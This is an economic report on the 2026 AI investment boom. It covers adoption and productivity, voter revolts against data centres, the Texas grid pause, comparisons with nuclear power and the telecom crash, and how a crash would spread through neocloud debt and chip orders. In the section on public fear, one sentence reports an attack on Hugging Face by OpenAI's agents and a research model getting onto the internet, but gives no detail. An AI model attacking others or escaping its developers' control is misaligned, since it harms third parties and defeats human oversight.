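Firms have also become better at predicting their own AI use. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. A Federal Reserve note (2026) shows that use in the first half of 2025 matched firms' plans, and plans made late that year also proved about right. This is mildly encouraging, because a firm that knows what it wants AI for is less likely to be experimenting.

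The share of American firms using AI rose by only about three percentage points in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September. Consumers and foreign customers account for part of the difference, but much of it must come from existing customers spending more, as the software company did. That makes the labs' revenue more vulnerable than it looks from the number of customers, since heavy users can cut their spending sharply without cancelling.

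### Is this a slow start or a failure?

Optimists explain weak early returns with the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out in a 2021 paper. In this account, a new general-purpose technology pays off only after firms retrain their staff, redesign their work and reorganise their records. Accountants treat most of this spending as a running cost, although it builds something that will last. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, which gives the curve its J shape.

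Suppose two companies spend the same amounts on AI and reorganisation. One succeeds and the other doesn't. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Spending by each company | Extra earnings, success | Extra earnings, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

After two years both companies are $5 million behind, so their accounts don't show which one will succeed. After five years the successful company is $2 million ahead and the other is $6 million behind.

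American factories took forty years to gain much from electricity, which fits this pattern. At first, owners mostly used electric motors to turn the shafts and belts that steam engines had turned, and saved little. They gained more once each machine had its own motor and they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Research that He and colleagues cite found that computers had raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions. OpenAI, which benefits if customers are patient, cites the same history, from steam engines to semiconductors, in *The state of enterprise AI* (2025).

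The comparison is flawed, since people remember electricity and computers because they succeeded. A company with a disappointing expert system in 1986 could have reasoned the same way and been wrong. Customers can also quit more easily now. A factory owner who had bought a motor still owned it during the dip, while a firm that rents AI can stop paying partway through, and is most likely to do so when its profits are falling for other reasons.

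If the J-curve applies, firms that have reorganised should be doing better, and there should be more of them each year. McKinsey's survey supports the first prediction. Nearly three-quarters of the firms that gain most from AI had fundamentally redesigned their work, compared with a quarter of the others. But only 92 respondents were in the group that gains most, successful firms may find it easier to reorganise, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganising. The second prediction has failed so far, since that group stayed at 6 percent of respondents, though one year is a short test.

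Developers' gains from AI can grow over time, but Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, drove most of the increase they saw. They looked at developers who adopted Claude Code as soon as it came out. The developers' gains shrank and then levelled off under two successive Claude models, and rose sharply only when Anthropic released a much better one, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. At the software company, developers who had used AI for three months were producing about 1.5 times as much as before, and those who had used it for nine months were producing twice as much. But the models improved over the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of experience.

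If AI progress stalls, customers who are still learning to use AI would keep getting more out of the models they had, and could justify spending more on them for years. But if Demirer and colleagues are right, customers' gains would stop growing soon after the models stopped improving.

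## Could a loss of public trust halt the boom?

Customers who benefit from AI may keep paying for it and still vote against the data centres that run it. In the United States, use of AI grew in 2026, but voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots that November. Public opposition has blocked or delayed individual projects, but by early December it had not reduced the largest companies' planned spending.

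### What people think of AI, and why they use it anyway

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, and stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025. Meanwhile, Pew found that the share of adults who had tried ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in mid-2023 to 34 percent in mid-2025.

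Answers to other repeated survey questions are less gloomy. In polls by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, though most still did not. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report, reported that across 26 countries, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2024. The share was 83 percent in China and 39 percent in the United States.

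Americans are more united against data centres. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 72 percent of voters would oppose a new one in their community, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. A Heatmap survey in August put opposition at 75 percent, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A year earlier, 44 percent of Americans had said they would welcome a data centre nearby, according to Fortune (2025). Opposition has probably grown since then, but these polls can't show by how much, because people who wouldn't welcome a data centre don't necessarily oppose one.

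People who use AI can oppose local data centres without contradicting themselves. The noise and lost farmland stay in the town that has the data centre, but a resident who pays $20 a month for a chatbot can use it equally well if the data centre is three states away, so she loses nothing as a customer by voting no. A local ban does not protect her electricity bill in the same way, because a grid spreads many of its costs over a whole region, including the costs of data centres in the next town. Opponents who care most about bills therefore have a reason to seek statewide limits.

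### The votes of 3 November

The count of 40 out of 41 comes from a note by JM Financial, an Indian broker, which NDTV Profit (2026) reported. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms the count, listing 41 local measures in ten states, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40.

Other counts are higher. Redbud Consulting counted at least 45 measures, and Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted at least 50 for the whole of 2026. According to *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026), voters had decided 47 of those 50 by 4 November, 46 of them against the industry. Some of the difference comes from how measures are counted. Ohio had 21 measures in 18 communities because Wilmington voted separately on four pieces of land, and counting Wilmington once would lower the total by three.

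The measures varied a lot, as the examples below show. The Ohio results come from radio station WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) and were unofficial when it was published.

| What the measure did | Example | Vote for limits |
|---|---|---|
| Banned data centres above a power limit | Trenton, Ohio: 25 megawatts | 80 percent |
| Banned all data centres | Hubbard, Ohio | 76 percent |
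| Stopped large new ones for a fixed time | Emporia, Kansas: ten years | Passed |
| Required a citywide vote on very large developments | Grove City, Ohio | 54.6 percent |
| Reversed a change in land use | Wilmington, Ohio: 545 acres | At least 79 percent |
| Made developers guarantee promised jobs and tax revenue before they get tax breaks | Perry, Ohio | 87 percent |

A 25-megawatt limit allows an ordinary data centre but not the kind AI companies want. Amazon had proposed a 1,000-megawatt campus beside Trenton, 40 times the limit.

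Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures rejected data centre development. This figure overstates national opposition. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, so the votes took place largely where opponents had already organised. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, cited in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, a much smaller majority than in most of the Ohio votes.

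Grove City had one of the closest results. Opponents of the measure had raised $145,000 from eight donors, while its supporters had raised about $3,500 from 34, according to WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026). The measure was also unusually broad, because its drafters avoided singling out data centres for fear that developers would sue the city for discriminating against an industry. Opponents warned that the measure would require residents to vote on a new high school. Either the money or the wording could explain the narrow margin.

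Some voters also punished officials. In Piqua, Ohio, commissioners had approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta in an emergency vote that let them skip the usual three readings. In November, residents voted three of them out, with at least 70 percent in favour of removal each time. WVXU often heard complaints in Ohio about secrecy, electricity bills, noise and water use.

The industry's one win on 3 November came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of some 430 voters rejected a measure to slow large industrial projects. On 1 December voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre by about 65 percent, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Construction had already begun in both towns, so a vote against the project risked losing the tax revenue without getting rid of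 the building. The developer in Clarksville had also given $150,000 to local schools. Money alone doesn't explain these results, though. Trenton had advertised a year without its general property tax and still voted four to one for a limit.

### What the measures can stop

A local measure applies only in the place that passed it, and often doesn't cover projects that officials have already approved. Many American states recognise "vested rights", under which a developer who has made enough progress on a project may finish it under the old rules. The property company Prologis is building a 250-megawatt site in Trenton, Ohio, and says the vote does not affect it. A lawyer who helped write the city's measure disagrees because only site work has taken place so far, according to WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*. Ohio's courts have not settled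 how much progress is enough for projects of this size.

The legal risk can fall on the town instead. The developer Thor Equities sued Urbana, Ohio, in June, after the city changed its rules and made a proposed data centre ineligible. Thor has offered to pay the city $50 million if it allows the project. If Urbana, a city of about 11,000 people, keeps fighting the suit and loses, it could owe more than $100 million, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). Urbana's voters banned data centres above 7.5 megawatts anyway.

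Courts also limit what voters may propose. In September the Ohio Supreme Court kept a second Wilmington measure off the ballot because it would have let residents sue data centres over zoning violations. A city can't create that right, so neither can its voters, according to Court News Ohio's *Proposed Data Center Regulations for Wilmington Will Not Be on November Ballot* (2026). Emporia was still waiting for a court to rule on whether its vote had been legal, Holzman reports in *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers*.

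The measures' political effect probably matters more than their text. Trenton had dropped its plan to annex land for Amazon's campus before the vote. The week after the vote, two zoning boards backed a ban in St. Clair Township, where part of that land lies, according to WCPO's *Saint Clair Township moves to block data centers*. One commissioner cited the ballot result.

Companies that already have permits may gain from this. National Law Review notes early signs that data centres with power and approvals are becoming more valuable because they face fewer new competitors. That fits the market's reaction on 5 November, when companies that still had to build lost the most.

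### States can do more than towns

A developer turned away by one town can try the next, but a state can block projects across a much larger area. On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered a pause on connecting new data centres to the state's main electricity grid until regulators had audited them. Large users had asked the grid's operator for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 percent of that was for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Even a tenth of the requested power would equal more than half the record. The operator also postponed a study of how much power it could offer the first group of projects.

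The audit covers each project's finances, power, water, ownership and effects on neighbours. Jacobs reported in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that regulators had already requested much of this information in a survey, but only 28 of 377 companies answered. The pause exempts data centres that supply their own power and those in parts of Texas served by other grids.

Lawyers and policy specialists disagreed about the importance of the Texas order. According to National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit*, the order had no end date and set no standard for passing the audit, but should help well-funded developers by clearing out speculative requests. Cobler's *Data center audit lacks specifics* (2026) reports that policy watchers doubted it would slow growth much. Both could be right, because removing projects nobody was going to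 build would shorten the queue without reducing construction.

Stricter limits may follow. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants to halt data centre projects immediately until Texas has stronger rules. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a conditional statewide pause, according to Hafeez's *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers*. But such promises have a poor record in state legislatures. By June 2026, 14 states had considered a pause (Rockefeller Institute, 2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. Virginia's lawmakers defeated a similar bill, and Georgia's let theirs lapse, according to McGuireWoods' *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry*. New York, however, has adopted a statewide moratorium. If Texas, the fastest-growing market in the country, did the same, developers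 would find it much harder to replace the lost sites.

### Agents, outages and public fear

AI also gave the public reasons for alarm in 2026 that had nothing to do with electricity, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the research model that got onto the internet in September. There is little sign that these incidents changed how people voted. Gallup reported in May, two months before the attack, that most Americans had concerns about data centres in their area. The people WVXU interviewed in Ohio talked about bills and secrecy, and the Texas audit contains no question about what the AI inside a data centre might do. An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The question combined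 the two subjects, so the result doesn't distinguish fear of AI from anger about a local data centre.

A run of computer failures in mid-November then led many people to suspect AI.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, worldwide | A bug introduced in July |
| 13 November | American air traffic communications | Replacement of a router in Arkansas |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank | A software bug |
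| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | United Airlines | A "technology-related issue" |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency (NSA) | None given |

PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* gives the causes of the Chase, Microsoft and FAA outages and calls them unrelated. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports that the aviation failure cancelled more than 18,000 flights, and dates it a day earlier than PYMNTS does. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress there was no evidence of a link between the outages.

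AI may still have played an indirect part. It has made software flaws much easier to find, so companies have to fix more of them, and faster, before attackers use them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026). A hurried fix can break something else. Representatives of big banks and the NSA privately told members of Congress that this was one possible cause of the outages, according to UNN's *Artificial intelligence may have indirectly triggered a series of large-scale IT outages* (2026), which cites another newspaper.

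The explanation doesn't fit every case. Replacing a router is not a software fix, and Microsoft's bug was four months old, so November's updates did not introduce it. The explanation is more plausible for JPMorgan's failure, which the bank's regulator plans to investigate.

Some people in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies anyway, and official denials did not necessarily calm them. Bri Frost of the security firm Cloud Range argues that companies lose trust when they rule out an attack before they finish investigating, even if they turn out to be right (Sunnucks (2026), in *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*). But two weeks after the outages, Clarksville voted for its data centre by a wide margin. This suggests that a national scare doesn't automatically lead to opposition to building data centres, though the evidence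 is weak because Clarksville is one small town and local benefits dominated the vote.

### How distrust could reduce investment

Of the ways a loss of public trust could halt the boom, the denial or delay of permits has the best evidence. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in about the next three months. In the second period, opponents blocked eight projects and delayed nine, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). The totals exaggerate the damage because they include the full value of delayed projects, such as a $17 billion development near Atlanta that was on hold because of a 180-day pause. The increase may also partly reflect more construction, which gives opponents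 more projects to oppose.

Even so, the four largest cloud companies raised their 2026 spending plans during the year. According to Martin, Frank Flight of Citadel Securities expected the November votes to delay projects but thought the effect on total investment would be smaller.

**Electricity prices.** In November 2025 Georgia's voters elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates the state's electricity companies, the party's first wins in statewide elections for state office there in nearly twenty years. One of them, Peter Hubbard, said voters worried most about affordability, with data centres a close second. Regulators who answer to such voters can make data centres pay for the power lines they need, as Abbott told Texas's regulators to do before he ordered the pause. So far this has more clearly raised the cost of building data centres than stopped anyone from building them.

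**Liability.** Courts could make AI expensive by awarding damages to people it has harmed, but no large payout has yet slowed a leading lab. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied, less than a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In disputes over data centres, developers are often the ones suing. Besides Urbana, Pulaski County in Arkansas faces a federal lawsuit over its new rules.

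Nothing suggests that distrust has driven away many customers, and in the third quarter Anthropic still had more customers than it could easily serve. A business might be quicker to leave after a serious breach of its own data, though it would probably switch to another AI company.

Employees can end their company's involvement in a project. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire, but other companies took over the work. A refusal by a few dozen of its best researchers would damage a lab more than thousands of signatures, because rivals compete hard for such people. However, those researchers could also easily find work elsewhere in the industry.

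### What stopped nuclear power?

American orders for nuclear reactors had already fallen sharply before the accident at Three Mile Island, although nuclear power is the usual example of an industry ruined by public fear. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down. It released little radiation, but it frightened the country, and American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades.

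| Year | Reactors ordered in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1973 | about 40 |
| 1974 | 28 |
| 1975 | 4 |
| 1976 | 3 |
| 1977 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 |

Reactor orders had fallen by about 95 percent before the accident. Until 1973, American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year, doubling every decade, and utilities ordered plants expecting this to continue. After that year's oil crisis, growth fell by more than half. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants, and construction costs were rising quickly. They eventually cancelled all 41 reactors they had ordered after 1973.

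Public opposition can't explain this collapse. In 1976 voters in seven states, including California and Ohio, rejected measures that would have restricted nuclear power. Missouri's voters did pass a law that year barring utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction. So voters were willing to act to keep their electricity bills down some years before most of them turned against reactors.

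The accident hurt plants that were already under construction. The federal regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then required changes to equipment, training and emergency plans. Each delay was expensive because interest rates were reaching record levels. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 12 percent would have paid $120 million in interest for every extra year. The combination of slow demand and stricter rules ended some projects that might have survived either one alone.

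Local opposition could then close even a completed plant. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island, New York, cost about $6 billion. After Three Mile Island it needed an emergency plan, but the surrounding county refused to take part, arguing that nobody could evacuate the area safely. In 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which had never operated commercially. The same year, voters in Sacramento, California, shut down a working reactor. They could do so because their public utility owned it, whereas no town has that power over a data centre owned by Amazon.

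AI in late 2026 resembles nuclear power in the 1970s in some ways. Interest rates are rising, much of the construction relies on debt, and local permission is getting harder to obtain. But demand for electricity had already weakened when the public turned against reactors, while demand for AI was still growing fast when voters turned against data centres. AI companies can also build elsewhere more easily, since a data centre in another state or country can serve the same customers.

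If demand for AI disappointed investors, the same local opposition would do far more harm. A company short of money would have little reason to spend years in court over a site it no longer needed, and lenders would be less patient with delays.

Even a complete halt to new orders need not reduce the use of existing systems. American reactors generated almost three times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1979, all of it from plants that utilities had ordered by 1973.

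## What would a crash do to AI companies, their data centres and the economy?

After American utilities stopped ordering reactors, they could still support themselves with revenue from the plants they already had. Some AI companies could do much the same if money for new data centres ran out. Others could not, because they need new money from lenders and investors to pay their current bills. A crash would probably hit the companies that depend on outside funding first and the profitable ones last. Lenders and investors would stop supplying money, neoclouds would default, labs would ask for easier terms on their computing contracts, hyperscalers would cut capital spending, and chip makers would lose orders.

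### How a crash would spread

By early December 2026, funding had started to shrink. Investors put $239.1 billion into AI companies worldwide in the first quarter, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, according to figures Minevich cites. One or two huge deals can distort such totals, and Amazon announced its $50 billion investment in OpenAI during the first quarter. Borrowers issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. The total for the year had passed $500 billion by 2 December, an average of about $45 billion a month. June was therefore exceptionally high, which makes the fall look steeper, but September was still only about half the average.

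The gap between what strong and weak borrowers pay also widened. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays over a safe benchmark such as a government bond, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A Reuters analysis in CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* measured how much typical spreads widened over the three months to early December.

| Bonds issued by | Rise in spread (basis points) |
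|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chip makers | 30 |
| Data centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured) | 557 |

An extra 15 basis points of interest on $1 billion of new debt costs $1.5 million a year, and an extra 557 costs $55.7 million. The size of the increase depends heavily on who rents the building. Spreads rose by 61 basis points for a company that leases a data centre to Amazon, and by 290 for one that leases a campus to CoreWeave.

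Neoclouds are the companies most likely to default, because the chips they borrow against lose value quickly. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips, borrowing $80 million of that at 10 percent interest and repaying it in five equal yearly parts. The chips bring in $50 million of rent in the first year and cost $10 million a year to run.

1. After two years the company still owes $48 million. In the third year it has to pay $16 million of this and $4.8 million of interest, or about $21 million.
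2. If a reliable customer has signed up for five years at the original rent, the company has $40 million left after running costs and pays easily.
3. If it rents the chips out month by month and rents have dropped 57 percent, it has $11.5 million left after running costs and is about $9 million short.

Rents for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by about 57 percent between late 2023 and October 2025, according to *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026). Neoclouds, the companies that rent out these chips, need another loan if falling rents leave them short of money, and they have only ageing chips to offer as security.

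No large neocloud was known to have defaulted by early December, though several were under strain. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that the British company Nscale's debt rose from $137.4 million to $5.5 billion in the three months to September, and that it disclosed it needed more cash. S&P downgraded the bonds of another company, Edged Compute, after power line delays pushed the opening of its Chicago data centre into 2028. Elon Musk predicted in October that most of the 200 or more neoclouds would not survive, because lenders had nearly stopped funding companies with no other large source of revenue. His company SpaceX competes with them, so he has a reason to talk them down. But Gartner, which does not compete with them, expects 80 percent to lose their independence by 2030 (Sözcü, *Yapay zeka balonunda büyük temizlik*, 2026).

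If an AI lab could not pay for its computing, its suppliers would suffer too. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its largest contracts, but a non-cancellable contract only gives the supplier a claim on whatever money the lab has. A cloud company might do better by accepting shares, or smaller payments over more years, than by suing its biggest customer. Anthropic has enough cash to put off such a renegotiation for a long time. OpenAI, however, has larger losses. Technology shares fell again on 4 December, partly because The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets, according to Dir.bg's *ОИСР: Буферите на световната икономика се изчерпват* (2026).

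Nvidia is the clearest example of a company backing away from its promises. In November it cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion, and they now apply only if the neoclouds find the money to buy the equipment, Waters reports. Under the new wording, a neocloud would not get Nvidia's support when it most needs it, which is when nobody else will lend to it.

Hyperscalers would cut spending by choice. If a company generates $100 billion and invests all of it, cutting investment by $40 billion would leave it with $40 billion in cash within the year, so its shareholders might welcome the cut. Oracle is an exception because its debts far exceed the cash it generates. But there was no sign of a general cut. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that analysts' forecasts of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2028 had risen from under $600 billion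 to over $1 trillion since December. Microsoft was dropping some neocloud suppliers but building more of its own capacity instead, which hurts neoclouds without reducing total spending.

A change in these plans would affect chip makers far more than their customers. Suppose a cloud company replaces a fifth of its chips every year and adds another 10 percent to grow, so it buys chips equal to 30 percent of its stock. If it stops growing, its orders drop to 20 percent, and the chip maker loses a third of those sales although nobody is using less AI. If it also keeps its old chips for an extra year, orders stop almost completely. Nvidia's doubled revenue shows that nothing like this had happened by November. One warning sign came late that month, when SpaceX reportedly cut the rent it charged for Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips by up to 35 percent. SpaceX may have been trying to fill its machines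 quickly, so the cut alone does not prove that demand was falling.

### The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002

The Nasdaq Composite closed at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and at 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002, a fall of 78 percent. It did not pass its old high until 2015. Many of the failed companies were small websites with few assets, but the heaviest borrowers were telecoms companies.

Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition in 1996, and new companies rushed to lay fibre-optic cable, which carries data as pulses of light through strands of glass. Many of them believed a claim WorldCom helped to spread, that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. Over three years, the claimed rate would have multiplied traffic about 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold at the actual rate. Engineers had also learned to send many colours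 of light down one strand, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. By most estimates, companies were using less than 5 percent of the fibre when the crash came.

Lenders then stopped lending, and the operators failed in turn. Winstar, a wireless operator, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent, which supplied and financed it, refused to lend it more money. New owners bought the networks for a small fraction of what they had cost.

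| Network | What went wrong | Who ended up with it |
|---|---|---|
| Global Crossing | Bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt | Singapore Technologies Telemedia, which paid $250 million for 61.5 percent |
| FLAG Telecom | Bankrupt in April 2002 | Reliance of India, for about $207 million |
| WorldCom | Bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud | Its creditors, then Verizon, which bought it in 2006 under the name MCI |
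| Tyco's undersea network | Its parent sold it at a huge loss | India's Tata group, for $130 million |

Established telephone companies such as Verizon survived the dot-com crash because millions of households paid them every month. Amazon had no profits, but it survived partly because it had sold nearly $700 million of bonds one month before the market peaked. Its shares still lost more than 90 percent. Anthropic, which sold its shares just in time, is in a similar position but has much larger cash reserves.

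Two differences make a repeat on this scale less likely. Much of the telecoms boom depended on companies with no other business, while the biggest spenders on AI are among the most profitable companies in the world. Most of the fibre was also idle, whereas Anthropic had too little computing power for its customers in the autumn of 2026. But the AI boom is larger relative to the economy, so an equally severe bust would do much more damage. By Parekh's figures, investment in the internet and telecoms peaked at 1.1 percent of American output, against 3.6 percent for AI and 2.2 percent for the railways.

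### What official scenarios assume

Central banks and international bodies have estimated the effects of an AI crash. Their figures are for hypothetical scenarios that involve different places and shocks.

| Source | Assumed shock | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, July 2026 | American shares fall 45 percent over six quarters, companies' borrowing spreads rise 350 basis points, and the dollar stays weaker | British output 2.2 percentage points lower |
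| OECD, December 2026 | A stock market slump, higher risk premiums and high energy prices, all together | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
| IMF, January 2026 | A sharp reassessment of AI profits sets off a market correction | World growth about 0.4 points lower |

The OECD's main forecast is world growth of 3.3 percent in both 2027 and 2028 (The Business Times, *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock*, 2026). Its bad case would therefore cut 2027 growth to 2.6 percent, a slowdown rather than a global recession, partly caused by energy prices. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, called the bad case "a pretty doom and gloom scenario" but not a prediction for the next year (Common Dreams, *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'*). The IMF's estimate (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but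 Warns of Correction Risk*) predates the November fall. In July the IMF still listed a fall in financial markets among the main risks (Portugal Global, *Global Economy in Crosscurrents of War and Technology*, 2026).

In the Bank of England's scenario, more expensive credit causes about half of the damage to Britain and falling shares cause about 36 percent. In November, however, share prices attracted most of the attention. The scenario's 45 percent fall in shares is about four times as deep as the S&P 500's was at its worst. The Bank expected British banks to withstand even this, since they had passed tougher stress tests. But its calculation assumed that government bond markets would keep working normally, and it warned that the harm could be greater if they did not. That assumption looked safer in July than in November, when the next edition of its report showed bond yields near their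 highest in two decades in several rich countries.

Falling shares would hurt the American economy by making people spend less. American shares were worth something over $70 trillion in mid-November, so a 45 percent fall would destroy about $31 trillion of wealth. By a common rule of thumb, people eventually cut their spending by 2 or 3 cents for each dollar they lose. That would be roughly $600 billion to $900 billion, or 2 to 3 percent of American output, though foreign investors would bear part of the loss. Companies would also build less, but many of the chips come from abroad, so Taiwan and South Korea would lose those sales. That is probably why Taiwan's market fell 17.5 percent in the week ending 20 November.

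These official estimates may be too mild. World growth fell from nearly 5 percent in 2000 to about 2.5 percent in 2001, more than three times the drop in the OECD's scenario, although the attacks of September 2001 and other troubles contributed. Governments also had more room to respond in 2001. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent that year, while in December 2026 investors expected it to raise rates again. A crash would reduce inflation and give central banks more freedom to cut rates, but only after spending had fallen.

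Debt is the hardest part to model. Hyperscalers' bonds, loans and other commitments exceeded $4 trillion by November, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). If some borrowers have pledged the same asset twice, as the BIS feared, their lenders would not know how much they had lost until the borrower failed.

### What would be left after a crash?

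People who think a crash would do lasting good usually point to the fibre. Cable that companies laid in 1999 was still carrying data twenty years later, because the glass hardly ages and engineers can raise its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Unused fibre also costs little to keep. This cheap capacity helped make online video and cloud computing affordable in the 2000s.

AI data centres would leave less behind than fibre networks. If 60 percent of the spending goes on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings that last 20, only 30 percent of the original value remains after five years. Fibre with a working life of 25 years would keep 80 percent. A bankrupt owner couldn't preserve the chips' value by storing them, because they lose value even when idle.

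Even the buildings may become outdated sooner than they should. The Bank of England warns that this can happen if a data centre can't support the newest chips, which need more power and cooling in the same space. Most of the debt so far has paid for buildings, and the loans often run for more than ten years, so a lender could end up owning a sound building that no leading AI company wants. Its next tenant would probably run ordinary websites and company software, and pay less.

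Of a data centre's assets, the connection to the electricity grid is likely to hold its value best. Feeley expects buyers after a crash to want sites that already have power, and to treat the chips much like old stock. The November votes against data centres strengthen his argument. Power lines and generating plants that companies paid for would also serve other customers for decades. But electricity costs more than data to move long distances, so a spare gigawatt in Ohio would mostly help people in or near Ohio.

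### Do bubbles pay for things nobody else would build?

The best-known argument that bubbles do good comes from the economist Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including the age of railways and the age of cars and mass production. In the first part of each, financiers chasing quick gains put far more money into new infrastructure than cautious investors would risk. The boom ends in a crash. If governments respond with suitable rules and institutions, a longer period follows in which ordinary businesses use the infrastructure and the benefits spread widely.

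Britain's railway mania of the 1840s fits this account, as does the fibre. Many railway shareholders lost heavily, and companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorised, but the country kept a national network.

Other examples suggest that a bubble isn't necessary. The United States paid for its interstate highways with fuel taxes. Public loans brought electricity to American farms in the 1930s, after private utilities had decided that rural lines would be unprofitable. Bubbles also lead investors to build the wrong things. By 2000 they had laid many cables between the same big cities, while most American homes with internet access still used slow telephone lines. A list of bubbles that left something useful also omits those that left little, as the American housing bubble did in towns full of empty new houses.

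Much of the AI construction would have gone ahead without a bubble, because the largest cloud companies generate enough cash to pay for most of it. The excess is concentrated in projects that depend on cheap debt, such as speculative sites with no tenant, and these are the least likely to be useful after a crash. In Perez's theory, a golden age after a crash depends on what governments do, so an AI crash would not guarantee one. Perez has also described AI as a development within the information revolution that began in the 1970s, which already had its crash in 2000.

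### Who would gain?

The richest companies would gain first, since they could buy sites and whole businesses from owners who had to sell. Consolidation had already begun before any large failure. Radiant, owned by the investment firm Brookfield, had merged with the British neocloud Ori, and investors were moving money into the few companies they expected to outlast the rest. After the telecoms crash, Verizon and its largest rival bought the two biggest long-distance companies within about five years. Fewer owners would not necessarily mean less AI. ABI Research expects many neoclouds to merge in 2027, but it also expects the number of neocloud data centres to triple by 2035.

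Small users, such as universities and start-ups that run their own models, would get cheaper computing for two or three years. If a new chip costs $30,000 and works for 40,000 hours, its owner pays 75 cents an hour for the chip and perhaps another 25 cents for electricity and upkeep. Someone who buys it from a bankrupt neocloud for $3,000, with 20,000 hours left, pays only 15 cents an hour for the chip and can break even by charging 40 cents, where the first owner needed a dollar. The low price could not last, because at 40 cents an hour nobody would buy new chips to replace the old ones.

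However, people who use a lab's chatbot might have to pay more. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that AI companies short of money will shrink, raise their prices and turn to military contracts. Chatbot prices could rise even as a glut made chips cheaper to rent, because labs would stop selling their services at a loss.

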